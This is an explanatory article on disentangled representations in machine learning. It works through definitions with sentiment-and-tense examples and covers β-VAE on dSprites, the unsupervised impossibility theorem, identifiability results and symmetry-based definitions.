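# Disentangled representations: what they are and how they relate to superposition and concept probing in language models

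## What a representation is and what it means to disentangle one

In machine learning, a representation is the form that data takes inside a model. A neural network receives a photograph as pixel values or a sentence as a string of word pieces, and turns it into lists of numbers on which all its later computation depends. A representation is disentangled when it uses different numbers for the different properties that vary in the data, such as an object's size and colour or a sentence's mood and tense.

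Researchers broadly agree on that much, but they disagree about what "keeps apart" requires. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the field had no widely accepted formal definition of disentanglement. Almudévar and Ortega (2024) reported the same in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*. This matters for language models because two people can disagree about whether the same network separates two concepts without either being mistaken.

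### Layers, activation vectors and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights. The list a layer produces for one input is called the layer's activation vector. Each entry is a coordinate, and the number of entries is the layer's dimension.

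An activation vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow of length 1 in that space. Multiplying the matching entries of the vector and the direction, then adding the products, gives how far the vector extends along the direction. For example, the vector (3, 1) extends 4/√2, or about 2.8, along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Each weighted sum in the next layer is the same kind of calculation, with the weights setting the direction. The next layer can therefore extract information stored along a direction in a single step, which is the main reason directions come up so often in work on neural networks.

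Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, whose hidden units are the model's neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers connect through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Every layer reads from the stream through weighted sums and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

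The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. In the simplified transformer of that 2021 paper, which ignores a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights of every layer that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. MLP neurons are different, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conclude that asking whether one coordinate stands for one concept only makes sense where the architecture makes the coordinates special. Even there, the architecture only makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, and they often don't. In the residual stream, one has to look for directions that stand for concepts.

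### The original aim

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review of the early deep learning literature, gave the field its aim of learning representations that separate the explanatory factors behind the data. The idea has older roots in Horace Barlow's work on factorial codes, which preserve all the information in the input and have statistically independent components. A factor is something that varies in the data independently of at least some other things. The review gives the example of an image, which results from light sources and the shapes and materials of objects. These factors interact, so any single pixel depends on all of them, and one object's shadow on another creates what looks like an edge where none exists. Yet the factors tend to change separately, and only a few change from one moment to the next.

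Bengio and colleagues distinguished disentangling from invariance. An invariant representation deliberately ignores some kinds of variation. For example, a face recogniser that produces the same output in any lighting discards information about the lighting. That is fine if no task will need this information, but a representation often has to serve several tasks, and it is hard to tell in advance which factors those tasks will need. Bengio and colleagues therefore advised separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical.

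Representing factors separately can also take fewer neurons. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience in which an animal sees four shapes in four colours. A code with one neuron for each combination needs sixteen neurons, while a code with one for each shape and one for each colour needs eight. The difference grows with each added factor.

A companion essay, *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), came closer to a definition. It suggested that factors might be things one could control separately, and it counted a representation as disentangled if a simple transformation, such as a linear one, could predict each factor from it, ideally using only a few of its elements. Linearity and the use of few elements are separate requirements, and much of the later disagreement about the word "disentangled" concerns how strictly to apply the second. The essay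 also described an early example in text, in which researchers trained a network on unlabelled Amazon customer reviews. Some hidden units specialised in the type of product (book, video, music) and others in whether the review was positive or negative, though the separation was never perfect.

### Two concepts in three codes

Sentiment and tense can illustrate the definitions. Both are concepts, which are factors that people can name and label. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes them among the four concepts it uses to test interpretability methods on language models. Here, *s* is sentiment, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and *t* is tense, with +1 for past and −1 for present. The following examples show three ways a layer with only two coordinates could store *s* and *t*.

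| Sentence | s | t | Aligned code (s, t) | Rotated code (s+t, s−t)/√2 | Product code (s, s·t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic loved the film | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| The critic loves the film | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, −1) |
| The critic hated the film | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) | (−1, −1) |
| The critic hates the film | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, 1) |

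In the aligned code each concept has a coordinate to itself. Reading the tense means looking at the second number and ignoring the first.

The rotated code contains the same four points, turned by 45 degrees and with the two entries swapped. Neither coordinate now corresponds to a single concept. A first entry of 1.41 means "positive and past", −1.41 means "negative and present", and 0 means only that the sentence is one of the other two. But each concept still has a direction. Projecting the vector onto (1, 1)/√2 gives ((s+t) + (s−t))/2, which is exactly *s*, and projecting it onto (1, −1)/√2 gives exactly *t*. A later layer can compute each with one weighted sum, so this code is as useful to that layer as the aligned one.

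Each of the two coordinates of the rotated code responds to a mixture of sentiment and tense, but the two concepts still have perpendicular directions in the two-dimensional layer. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so mixed coordinates alone do not establish it.

In the product code the first entry is the sentiment and the second is the product of sentiment and tense. The tense is fully recoverable, since multiplying the two entries gives s·s·t, and s·s is always 1. Multiplying two entries, however, is something no weighted sum can do. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activation vectors to predict a labelled concept. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant, and predicts one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. For tense in the product code, such a probe with weights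 *a* and *b* and constant *c* would have to satisfy four conditions:

- a + b + c > 0 for "loved"
- −a − b + c > 0 for "hated"
- a − b + c < 0 for "loves"
- −a + b + c < 0 for "hates"

Adding the first two inequalities gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no choice of weights works. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four sentences right, and if the four are equally common, neither coordinate correlates with tense.

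Whether a representation is disentangled depends on which factors one has in mind. The product code is disentangled if the two factors are "sentiment" and "whether positive goes with past", because each coordinate then corresponds to one factor. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about linear representations in the toy-model paper.

### Three meanings of one word

The names that follow are labels for use here. Most authors simply write "disentangled" for whichever of these properties they mean.

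**Coordinate disentanglement** requires each factor to have its own coordinate, up to reordering and rescaling. The aligned code has this property, and so would (−3t, 2s). *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) defines complete disentanglement as a one-to-one match between the learned coordinates and those of the true representation. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) likewise call a representation disentangled only if it recovers the factors on separate axes. They call a code like the rotated one "linearly entangled", meaning that it preserves all the information about the factors but spreads it across the coordinates.

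**Subspace disentanglement** is more permissive. Each factor must have its own direction or subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat sheet through the origin), but these need not line up with the coordinates. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) take this view in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* and accept any rotation of the axes. The rotated code for the four points is therefore disentangled by their definition, though not by the stricter one. Allowing subspaces with more than one dimension also accommodates factors that do not fit on a line. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, mention the angle of an object, which a network may represent more naturally by its cosine and sine, because 359 degrees and 0 degrees are then close together.

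**Interventional disentanglement** requires that changing the part of the representation assigned to one factor change that factor and no other. In the rotated code, adding (1.41, 1.41) to the vector for "hates" gives the vector for "loves", and adding it to the vector for "hated" gives the vector for "loved", so the sentiment changes and the tense doesn't. Changing a single coordinate doesn't work, because reversing the sign of the first entry for "loved" gives the vector for "hates", which changes both concepts. In the product code, no single vector changes the sentiment in both tenses. Getting from "hates" to "loves" takes (2, −2), and getting from "hated" to "loved" takes (2, 2), so one would need to know the tense before editing the sentiment.

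Definitions of disentanglement differ in where they place the intervention. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) treats a factor as disentangled when intervening on it makes a specific change in the generated data. Suter and colleagues intervene on the world, for example by changing an object's colour, and check that the part of the code that represents its shape does not change. Their test examines how the data affect the code. Work on language models mostly needs to know how the code affects the output, since the practical question is whether an edit inside the network has only the intended effect.

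That path runs through the rest of the network, so the first two properties cannot guarantee the third. For example, the aligned code separates sentiment and tense cleanly, but a later layer might write in the past tense whenever *t* is +1 or *s* is −1. Changing the first coordinate of "The critic loves the film" from +1 to −1 would then make the output negative and also put it in the past tense. This would happen because the later layer uses sentiment for two purposes, not because of a flaw in the representation.

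All three properties require more than the presence of the information. Almudévar and Ortega call the weaker property explicitness, meaning that the representation retains everything the input could tell about a factor. They note that it is desirable in any representation and has no special link to disentanglement. All three codes in the table satisfy it, as does the raw sentence, but the product code fails every one of the stricter requirements. A linear readout is a somewhat harder test, but it can also succeed without disentanglement. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that even a sufficiently large set of random nonlinear features will allow one.

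A network can represent two factors separately even when they are related in the world. In Almudévar and Ortega's example, yellow bananas are common and yellow strawberries are very unlikely, so a coordinate that encodes only a fruit's shape still carries information about its colour. Similarly, if most of the negative reviews in a collection were in the past tense, the first coordinate of the aligned code would predict tense better than chance. The code would separate the two factors as well as before, but a test that checked only for a statistical link between that coordinate and tense would wrongly count against it.

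### Finding the directions in a real network

In the example, the formula gives the right directions. A language model's residual stream has thousands of coordinates and no formula, so researchers need methods for finding the directions and checking what they do. A linear probe is one such method, and it needs labelled examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature here is a unit that a network or a decomposition method uses, and researchers have to test whether it matches a concept that people would recognise.

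Steering changes an activation vector along a chosen direction or feature to alter what the model does, as adding (1.41, 1.41) did in the rotated code. It is the usual way to check for interventional disentanglement in a language model because it shows how the later layers process the change.

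## Learning one coordinate per factor from images of simple shapes

In the late 2010s, a line of work on image models tried to get networks to learn coordinate disentanglement, with one number for size, another for position and so on, from unlabelled pictures alone. Much of this work builds on *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), which proposed a small change to an existing network called the variational autoencoder (VAE).

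To check whether the method worked, they generated images whose factors they knew. The dataset, now known as dSprites, contains 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one shape. There is one image for each combination of three shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. The network received only the pixels, and the researchers compared its code with the factors afterwards.

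### The variational autoencoder and its objective

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the code. For dSprites, the code had ten coordinates, while each image had 4,096 pixels.

A VAE adds noise to the code. For each coordinate *j* the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, and the decoder receives a random draw, z_j = μ_j + σ_j·ε_j, where ε_j is standard Gaussian noise (mean 0, variance 1). The noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images *x*:

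E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the noise, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, q(z|x) is the cloud of possible codes for one image, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution in which every coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the cloud is from the prior. For Gaussians it has a simple formula, a sum over the coordinates of

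½(μ_j² + σ_j² − ln σ_j² − 1)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image is pure noise, so it carries no information and adds nothing to the KL term. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes information, and β sets the penalty per nat. The original VAE has β = 1. Higgins and colleagues derived the general form by seeking the best reconstruction subject to a limit on the KL divergence, which makes β the multiplier that enforces the limit.

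### Why a higher price produces aligned codes

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offered an explanation. Adding a nat of information to the code improves the training objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than β nats. With a large β, the encoder keeps its noise high, so the codes for different images overlap and the decoder sometimes mistakes one image for another. These mistakes lower the log-probability least when images with nearby codes look alike, so training favours codes that change smoothly with the image. The paper showed this with pictures of a single blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates, with sudden jumps, whereas a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

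A high penalty on information also makes the network encode the most useful information first. Misplacing a shape by a few pixels adds much more error to a pixel-by-pixel reconstruction than getting its rotation slightly wrong. To test this, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true dSprites factors and let it transmit gradually more information about them. Below 5 nats it transmitted only position. It added size at about 6 nats, then shape, and by about 24 nats the reconstructions also showed the right rotation.

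These two effects explain why the code should be smooth and economical, but such a code could still mix the factors. The factors align with individual coordinates because the encoder can set a separate noise level for each coordinate but not for a diagonal direction.

Suppose the decoder can tolerate noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 in position but 0.5 in size. An aligned code uses σ = 0.1 for one coordinate and σ = 0.5 for the other, and the σ terms of the KL formula add up to about 2.1 nats. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, the noise in each coordinate affects both factors equally, so the variance of the noise in position is the average of the two coordinates' variances. Setting σ = 0.1 for both coordinates holds that variance at 0.01 with the lowest KL, but the σ terms then add up to about 3.6 nats, and the code stores size more precisely than necessary. The μ terms have the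 same total in both codes, so the aligned code's KL is 1.5 nats lower, and with β = 4 its advantage in the objective is about 6.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, made this argument rigorous. They first showed that without the restriction to independent noise, the VAE objective has the same value for every rotation of the code. They then analysed the usual situation, in which each coordinate is either precise or pure noise, and proved that independent noise pushes the decoder towards local orthogonality, where small changes to different coordinates change the image's vector of pixel values in perpendicular directions. The title calls this an accident because the designers of the VAE presumably chose independent noise to make the calculations easier.

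The mechanism works only if the factors need different precision. If position and size both needed σ = 0.1, the rotated code would use no more information than the aligned one. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are in this situation, and they took equal shares of the information in the experiment with the growing limit. Even so, Higgins and colleagues found one coordinate for each, aligned with the image's axes, and reported that such alignment was very common but not guaranteed.

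### What β bought and what it cost

Higgins and colleagues measured disentanglement by how accurately a linear classifier could identify a factor shared by pairs of images. They generated pairs with the same value for one factor and random values for the others, then averaged the absolute differences between the two codes over many pairs. The classifier predicted the shared factor from this average. If one coordinate stores size, its average difference will be close to zero when size is the shared factor, which makes that factor easy to identify.

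On dSprites, a β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, and a plain VAE of the same architecture scored 61.58%. Principal component analysis scored 84.9%, and the raw pixels scored 45.75%. The only method to match the β-VAE was DC-IGN, which needs some information about the factors during training. The β-VAE's code had one coordinate for horizontal position, one for vertical position and one for size. Rotation took up two coordinates that behaved roughly like a cosine and a sine, so the code did not have exactly one coordinate for every factor. Higgins and colleagues did not report a coordinate for shape.

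Raising β makes the reconstructions blurrier, and factors that affect few pixels can drop out of the code altogether. Disentanglement rises with β and then falls, because a code that can't carry enough information for all the factors has to compress several of them together. Reconstruction error can't be used to choose β, since the sharpest images often came from entangled codes. Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing β with a small set of labelled images or, if none are available, by changing each coordinate in turn and looking at the resulting pictures. Both methods rely on a person's knowledge of the factors.

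### The impossibility theorem

In the 2018 paper that questioned the field's common assumptions, Locatello and colleagues proved that some outside knowledge is unavoidable. A case with two factors shows why. Let z₁ be size and z₂ horizontal position, both rescaled to be independent standard Gaussians, and let a decoder *g* turn them into images. Now define a second pair of numbers by rotating the first pair by 45 degrees:

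w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₁ and w₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var z₁ − Var z₂) = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So (w₁, w₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A second decoder can undo the rotation, with z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2, and then apply *g*. It produces the same images with the same probabilities.

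In the second model, however, each number in *w* depends on both factors. Raising the size from 0 to 1 at a fixed position moves (w₁, w₂) from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). *w* is an entangled code if the first model describes how the images were made, and *z* is entangled if the second does. Images alone provide no evidence for choosing between the two models, no matter how many there are.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave such a distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. The proof stretches each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. The theorem therefore also covers factors spread evenly over a square, even though rotating the square directly would change its outline.

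The problem goes beyond the choice of axes, so it affects subspace disentanglement too, even though that allows any rotation. Rotating each point of the Gaussian cloud by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre also leaves the distribution unchanged, because every circle around the centre maps onto itself. But lines of constant size become spirals, so size no longer has a direction in that code.

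The theorem shows that no method that learns only from unlabelled examples can be guaranteed to find the true factors if any model with independent factors might have produced the data. A particular method may still succeed on a particular dataset, so the β-VAE's result on dSprites is consistent with the theorem. Success requires an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues stress that the method must prefer certain codes, as the β-VAE does through its independent noise, and that the data must also be of a kind for which those codes are the true ones.

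### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well the existing methods' preferences worked in practice. They compared six methods, all VAEs with an extra penalty: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. AnnealedVAE gradually relaxes the limit on information during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the coordinates, and the DIP-VAEs push the coordinates' covariances towards zero.

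Every method used the same network architecture and a ten-coordinate code. The researchers trained each method on each of seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (which determine the starting weights and other random choices in training), for a total of 12,600 models. Four datasets were dSprites and three variants of it, with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. The other three showed cars, toys and simple three-dimensional scenes. They rated each model with six disentanglement scores, including the guessing test and DCI, which is based on how much each coordinate helps to predict each factor.

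The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. A good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good setting, and no method was consistently best across the datasets.

The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and other quantities that need no labels showed no consistent relation to the scores. Choosing settings on a labelled dataset and reusing them on another helped only a little. A setting selected with one score on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% with a different dataset, and to 54.9% with a different dataset and a different score, which is only slightly better than chance.

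They also tested the belief that disentangled codes make later learning easier by training standard classifiers to predict the true factors from the code. On dSprites and its variants, models with higher disentanglement scores usually gave more accurate predictions, but on other datasets the link was weak or absent. To test whether more disentangled codes needed fewer examples, they divided the accuracy after 100 training examples by the accuracy after 10,000, and found no reliable benefit.

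Few of the models were well disentangled, so the negative result on later tasks is weak evidence about what a dependable method would achieve, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledged. The instability is harder to dismiss. They fixed the penalty strengths in advance, and another range might have suited some methods better, but it would not have removed the large differences between runs that differed only in their random seed.

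### Identifiability

Unsupervised learning lacks identifiability in this setting. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as identifiable if no two different parameter settings give the same data distribution. If a model is identifiable, a learner that fits the data perfectly also finds the true factors and the true decoder. In practice, researchers settle for a weaker guarantee, that the learner recovers the factors up to a stated set of harmless changes, such as reordering them or rescaling each one separately. The paper also proves that a VAE cannot be identifiable if its prior is a single fixed distribution, whether or not the factors in it are independent.

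Statisticians knew about this problem long before VAEs existed. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as several voices from several microphones. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are identifiable. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that they are not identifiable under general nonlinear mixing. Identifiability then requires extra information about the examples or restrictions on how the factors produce the data.

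### Pairs of images

One source of extra information is a pair of images that share some factors. Two neighbouring video frames, for example, usually show the same objects in the same light, with only a few things moved. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed a theory of when such partial information is enough to disentangle the factors, and tested three kinds: labels for some of the factors, pairs that match in a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

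Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that a model can learn one coordinate per factor from pairs of images without being told which factors each pair shares. If two images differ only in size, one coordinate changes in the aligned code, but both change in the rotated code. Training that favors codes in which few coordinates change between the two images will therefore reject the rotated code.

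Their theorem guarantees one coordinate per factor, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each coordinate, under several conditions. The factors must be independent and continuous, the process that turns them into images must be smooth and reversible, and the number of factors that change must be constant and known. For each factor, there must also be two possible patterns of sharing that have only that factor in common. Otherwise, two factors that always stay the same together could remain mixed.

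The practical method relaxes some of these requirements. It encodes both images and measures how far apart the two distributions of codes are in each coordinate. It treats coordinates with small differences as shared and replaces their two values with an average before decoding. The cut-off is halfway between the smallest and largest differences, so the method estimates the number of changed factors without being given it.

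The researchers compared 6,000 models trained with pairs to 9,000 trained without them on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm. The models trained on pairs were clearly better disentangled, and usually did best at β = 1, where there is no extra penalty on information. They remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to pick the best of the models trained without pairs. The training loss on the pairs also helped identify the good runs, which solved the selection problem of the earlier study.

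Results on later tasks were also better. In one test, a classifier learned to recognise a factor, such as shape, from training data in which another factor never varied (every object might be red, say), and was then tested on objects with all the other values of that second factor. Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to do better. On a visual reasoning puzzle, they did better only when there were few training examples. However, the researchers made the pairs artificially, by redrawing some of the factors in datasets whose factors they already knew. In video of an ordinary street, there would be no guarantee that only a few factors change at a time.

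### A second observed variable

Khemakhem and colleagues used a different kind of information, an extra variable *u* that comes with each example, such as a class label, the time of a recording or the previous data point. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on *u*, and assumes that the factors are independent once *u* is known.

In the Gaussian example, this excludes the rotation. Suppose the images come from two sources. In source A, size has variance 1 and position has variance 4, and in source B the variances are swapped. After the rotation, the covariance of w₁ and w₂ is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5 in source A and +1.5 in source B, so w₁ and w₂ are not independent within either source. Source A alone would not be enough, because rescaling position to variance 1 before rotating would leave the covariance at zero. But in source B, the same rescaling gives size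 variance 4 and position variance ¼, and the rotation produces a covariance of about 1.9.

The theorem requires the factors' distributions to belong to the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, and to vary with *u*. The decoder may be almost any function that never maps two codes to the same image. A learner then recovers the factors, except that each may be transformed and the results linearly mixed. The mixing reduces to a reordering if, roughly, *u* affects more than just the factors' means. On synthetic data with known factors, the iVAE came close to the true model and an ordinary VAE did not. In practice, a suitable *u* is hard to find because the factors have to be independent within each of its values. Among images labeled "outdoor photograph", for example, many factors still vary together, such as sunlight and shadows.

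### Restricting how factors act on the image

The remaining approach restricts the decoder instead of adding information about individual examples. Earlier work required, for example, that the decoder preserve distances or angles locally, or that each factor affect few of the observed values. A related assumption, that few features are active at once, underlies the sparse autoencoders that researchers apply to language models. Two recent papers argue that restricting the decoder in a similar way can replace the assumption of statistical independence.

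*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines separate factors by how they act on the data. Its simplest criterion is that no two factors affect the same pixel. The learned factors match the true ones locally if the true factors meet this criterion, none of them splits into smaller parts that also act on separate pixels, and the learned decoder has the same property. Under mild conditions on the space of factors, they match everywhere. A weaker criterion allows two factors to affect some of the same pixels as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. It needs further conditions, including that the learned decoder's dependence on its factors is no denser than the true decoder's. Other criteria are based on sparsity or on how factors interact. None of these criteria restricts how often combinations of factors occur, so the factors may be correlated.

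Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that the factors have an orthogonal influence, meaning that at every point, a small change in one factor alters the image in a direction perpendicular to the change from any other factor. They add a technical condition that any interaction between factors must already show up when the factors vary one at a time. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, this suffices for identifiability. For dependent factors, they assume instead that each factor has a bounded range and that every combination of values is possible, however rare. This assumption excludes rotating a square by 45 degrees, because in the resulting diamond the first coordinate can reach its largest value only when the second is zero.

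The two assumptions give different results for an upright white square from dSprites on a black background. Enlarging the square brightens pixels along all four edges. Moving it to the right brightens pixels along the right edge and darkens pixels along the left. The pixels that respond to horizontal position are a subset of those that respond to size, so both of the pixel-based criteria of Matthes and colleagues fail. Orthogonality holds because the contributions of the left and right edges to the inner product of the two changes cancel. For a heart, whose top and bottom differ, the changes from size and vertical position need not be orthogonal. The pixel-based criteria suit scenes with several separate objects better than they suit the properties of a single object.

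Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result is consistent with the theorem, which allows assumptions about how the data arise. It shows that the assumption needed can be fairly natural and need not involve labels, pairs or statistical independence. But a set of photographs alone cannot establish whether the assumption holds for them, because an entangled model without the orthogonality property could fit them just as well.

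Real data also contain noise that may depend on the factors. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, give the example of a chest X-ray, where illness affects how deeply the patient breathes in, and both affect the image. Their guarantee for individual factors holds if this dependence is weak enough, the factors are independent and each affects the data sparsely. If the dependence is stronger, they can only bound the error for the factors as a group.

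To test their theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 invertible networks on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Networks trained with the orthogonality constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, and did about as well on dependent factors as on independent ones. Those trained without it fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors.

They also removed the independent noise from the β-VAE, letting the encoder produce clouds of codes with more flexible shapes, and changed nothing else. Over ten seeds on dSprites, the average DCI score, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.19 to 0.10, and the average on the guessing test fell from 82% to 73%. On the dataset of three-dimensional scenes, DCI fell from 0.53 to 0.18. This supports Rolínek and colleagues' explanation that the disentanglement comes largely from the noise. The 0.19 is also far below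 the 99% that Higgins and colleagues reported in 2017 for the same method on the same images. Part of that gap comes from the models and part from the choice of score, since the same β-VAEs averaged 82% on the guessing test.

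## Defining disentanglement by symmetry: a grid world and the days of the week

The factors in dSprites are known because researchers generated the images from them, but photographs and text come with no such list. In their 2018 paper on the definition of disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues proposed defining factors by the changes that are possible in a world. They borrowed the idea from physics, where a symmetry is a transformation that changes some aspects of a system and leaves others unchanged. An apple that rolls across a table changes its position but remains an apple.

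### A world that wraps around

Their main example is a grid world with one object. The object can step left, right, up or down, and its colour can step along a circular scale of hues. The grid also wraps around, so an object that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom.

These moves form a group, which is a set of transformations where doing any two in succession gives another member of the set. The set must include doing nothing, and every member must have a member that undoes it. How a longer sequence is bracketed must also make no difference, which is always true of moves. On a grid with four columns, the sideways moves are 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps to the right. Three steps followed by two amount to one step, and three steps right undo one step right. These sideways moves form the cyclic group of order 4.

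A group action is a rule for what each transformation does to each state. For example, one step right takes the object from column 3 to column 0 and leaves its row and colour unchanged. Sideways moves, vertical moves and colour changes do not affect one another and can be applied in any order with the same result. The group is therefore a direct product, G = G_x × G_y × G_c, in which every transformation consists of one sideways move, one vertical move and one colour change.

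### The definition

Let *f* be the function that takes a state *w* of the world to the network's vector for it, by way of an image. The function is equivariant if

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

for every transformation *g* and every state *w*. On the left, one moves the object and then encodes the new image. On the right, one encodes the old image and then changes the vector. Equivariance means that both routes end at the same vector.

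For Higgins and colleagues, a representation is disentangled with respect to a split G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if it meets three conditions:

1. G acts on the representation space Z.
2. The function *f* is equivariant.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that Gᵢ changes only Zᵢ and leaves every other part fixed.

In the grid world, a step to the right may change the part of the vector for horizontal position but not the parts for vertical position and colour. This is a form of subspace disentanglement, so a part can have several dimensions.

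Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proved in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that a code with the same vector for every state meets these conditions for any split, because every move can then leave the vector unchanged. A useful definition must therefore also require the code to keep the information about the factors.

Higgins and colleagues added a stricter version, linear disentanglement, in which each move must multiply its part of the vector by a matrix. A later layer could then compute the effect of a move with weighted sums.

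### Why a wrapping factor needs a circle

Suppose one coordinate *z* stores the column and a step to the right is linear, so it multiplies *z* by a fixed number *a*. After N steps the object is back where it started, so aᴺ·z = z, and unless *z* is zero, aᴺ = 1. The only real solutions are a = 1 and, if N is even, a = −1. If a = 1, every column has the same value, and if a = −1, the value alternates, so it shows only whether the column is odd or even. One coordinate is therefore enough for a factor with two values, like the tense in the earlier example, but not for three or more columns.

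Two coordinates are enough to encode the column. In a grid with N columns, column *x* sits at an angle of 360·x/N degrees on a circle, and its code is the cosine and sine of that angle. With four columns, the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A step to the right is a quarter turn, which takes (u, v) to (−v, u), and four steps return to the start. Higgins and colleagues gave each of the three factors its own circle, for six coordinates, and each move rotates one circle and leaves the other two unchanged.

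Linear disentanglement therefore rules out coordinate disentanglement for any factor that wraps around and has three or more values. Such factors are also harder to steer. In the rotated code for sentiment and tense, adding one fixed vector turned negative into positive for every sentence. On the circle, moving from column 0 to column 1 requires adding (−1, 1), but moving from column 1 to column 2 requires adding (−1, −1), so no single vector moves every column one step right.

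For a grid whose horizontal and vertical positions both wrap around, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues concluded that a linear disentangled code with two coordinates must be constant, and that four coordinates suffice. Their proof overlooks the case a = −1, where each step flips the sign of a coordinate, but the conclusion holds for codes that tell apart three or more positions along each axis.

Without the linearity requirement, a representation can use one coordinate per factor. Higgins and colleagues trained a variant of the β-VAE on images of the grid world and got three coordinates, roughly proportional to column, row and hue. Each move changed only the corresponding coordinate. But the representation didn't preserve the wrapping, since the last column and column 0 lay at opposite ends of a line.

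### Choosing the split

A group can split in more than one way, and the definition does not determine which split to use. For example, a code might have a two-dimensional part for position, with axes that run diagonally across the grid. This code is disentangled if all changes of position count as a single group, but entangled if sideways and vertical moves count separately.

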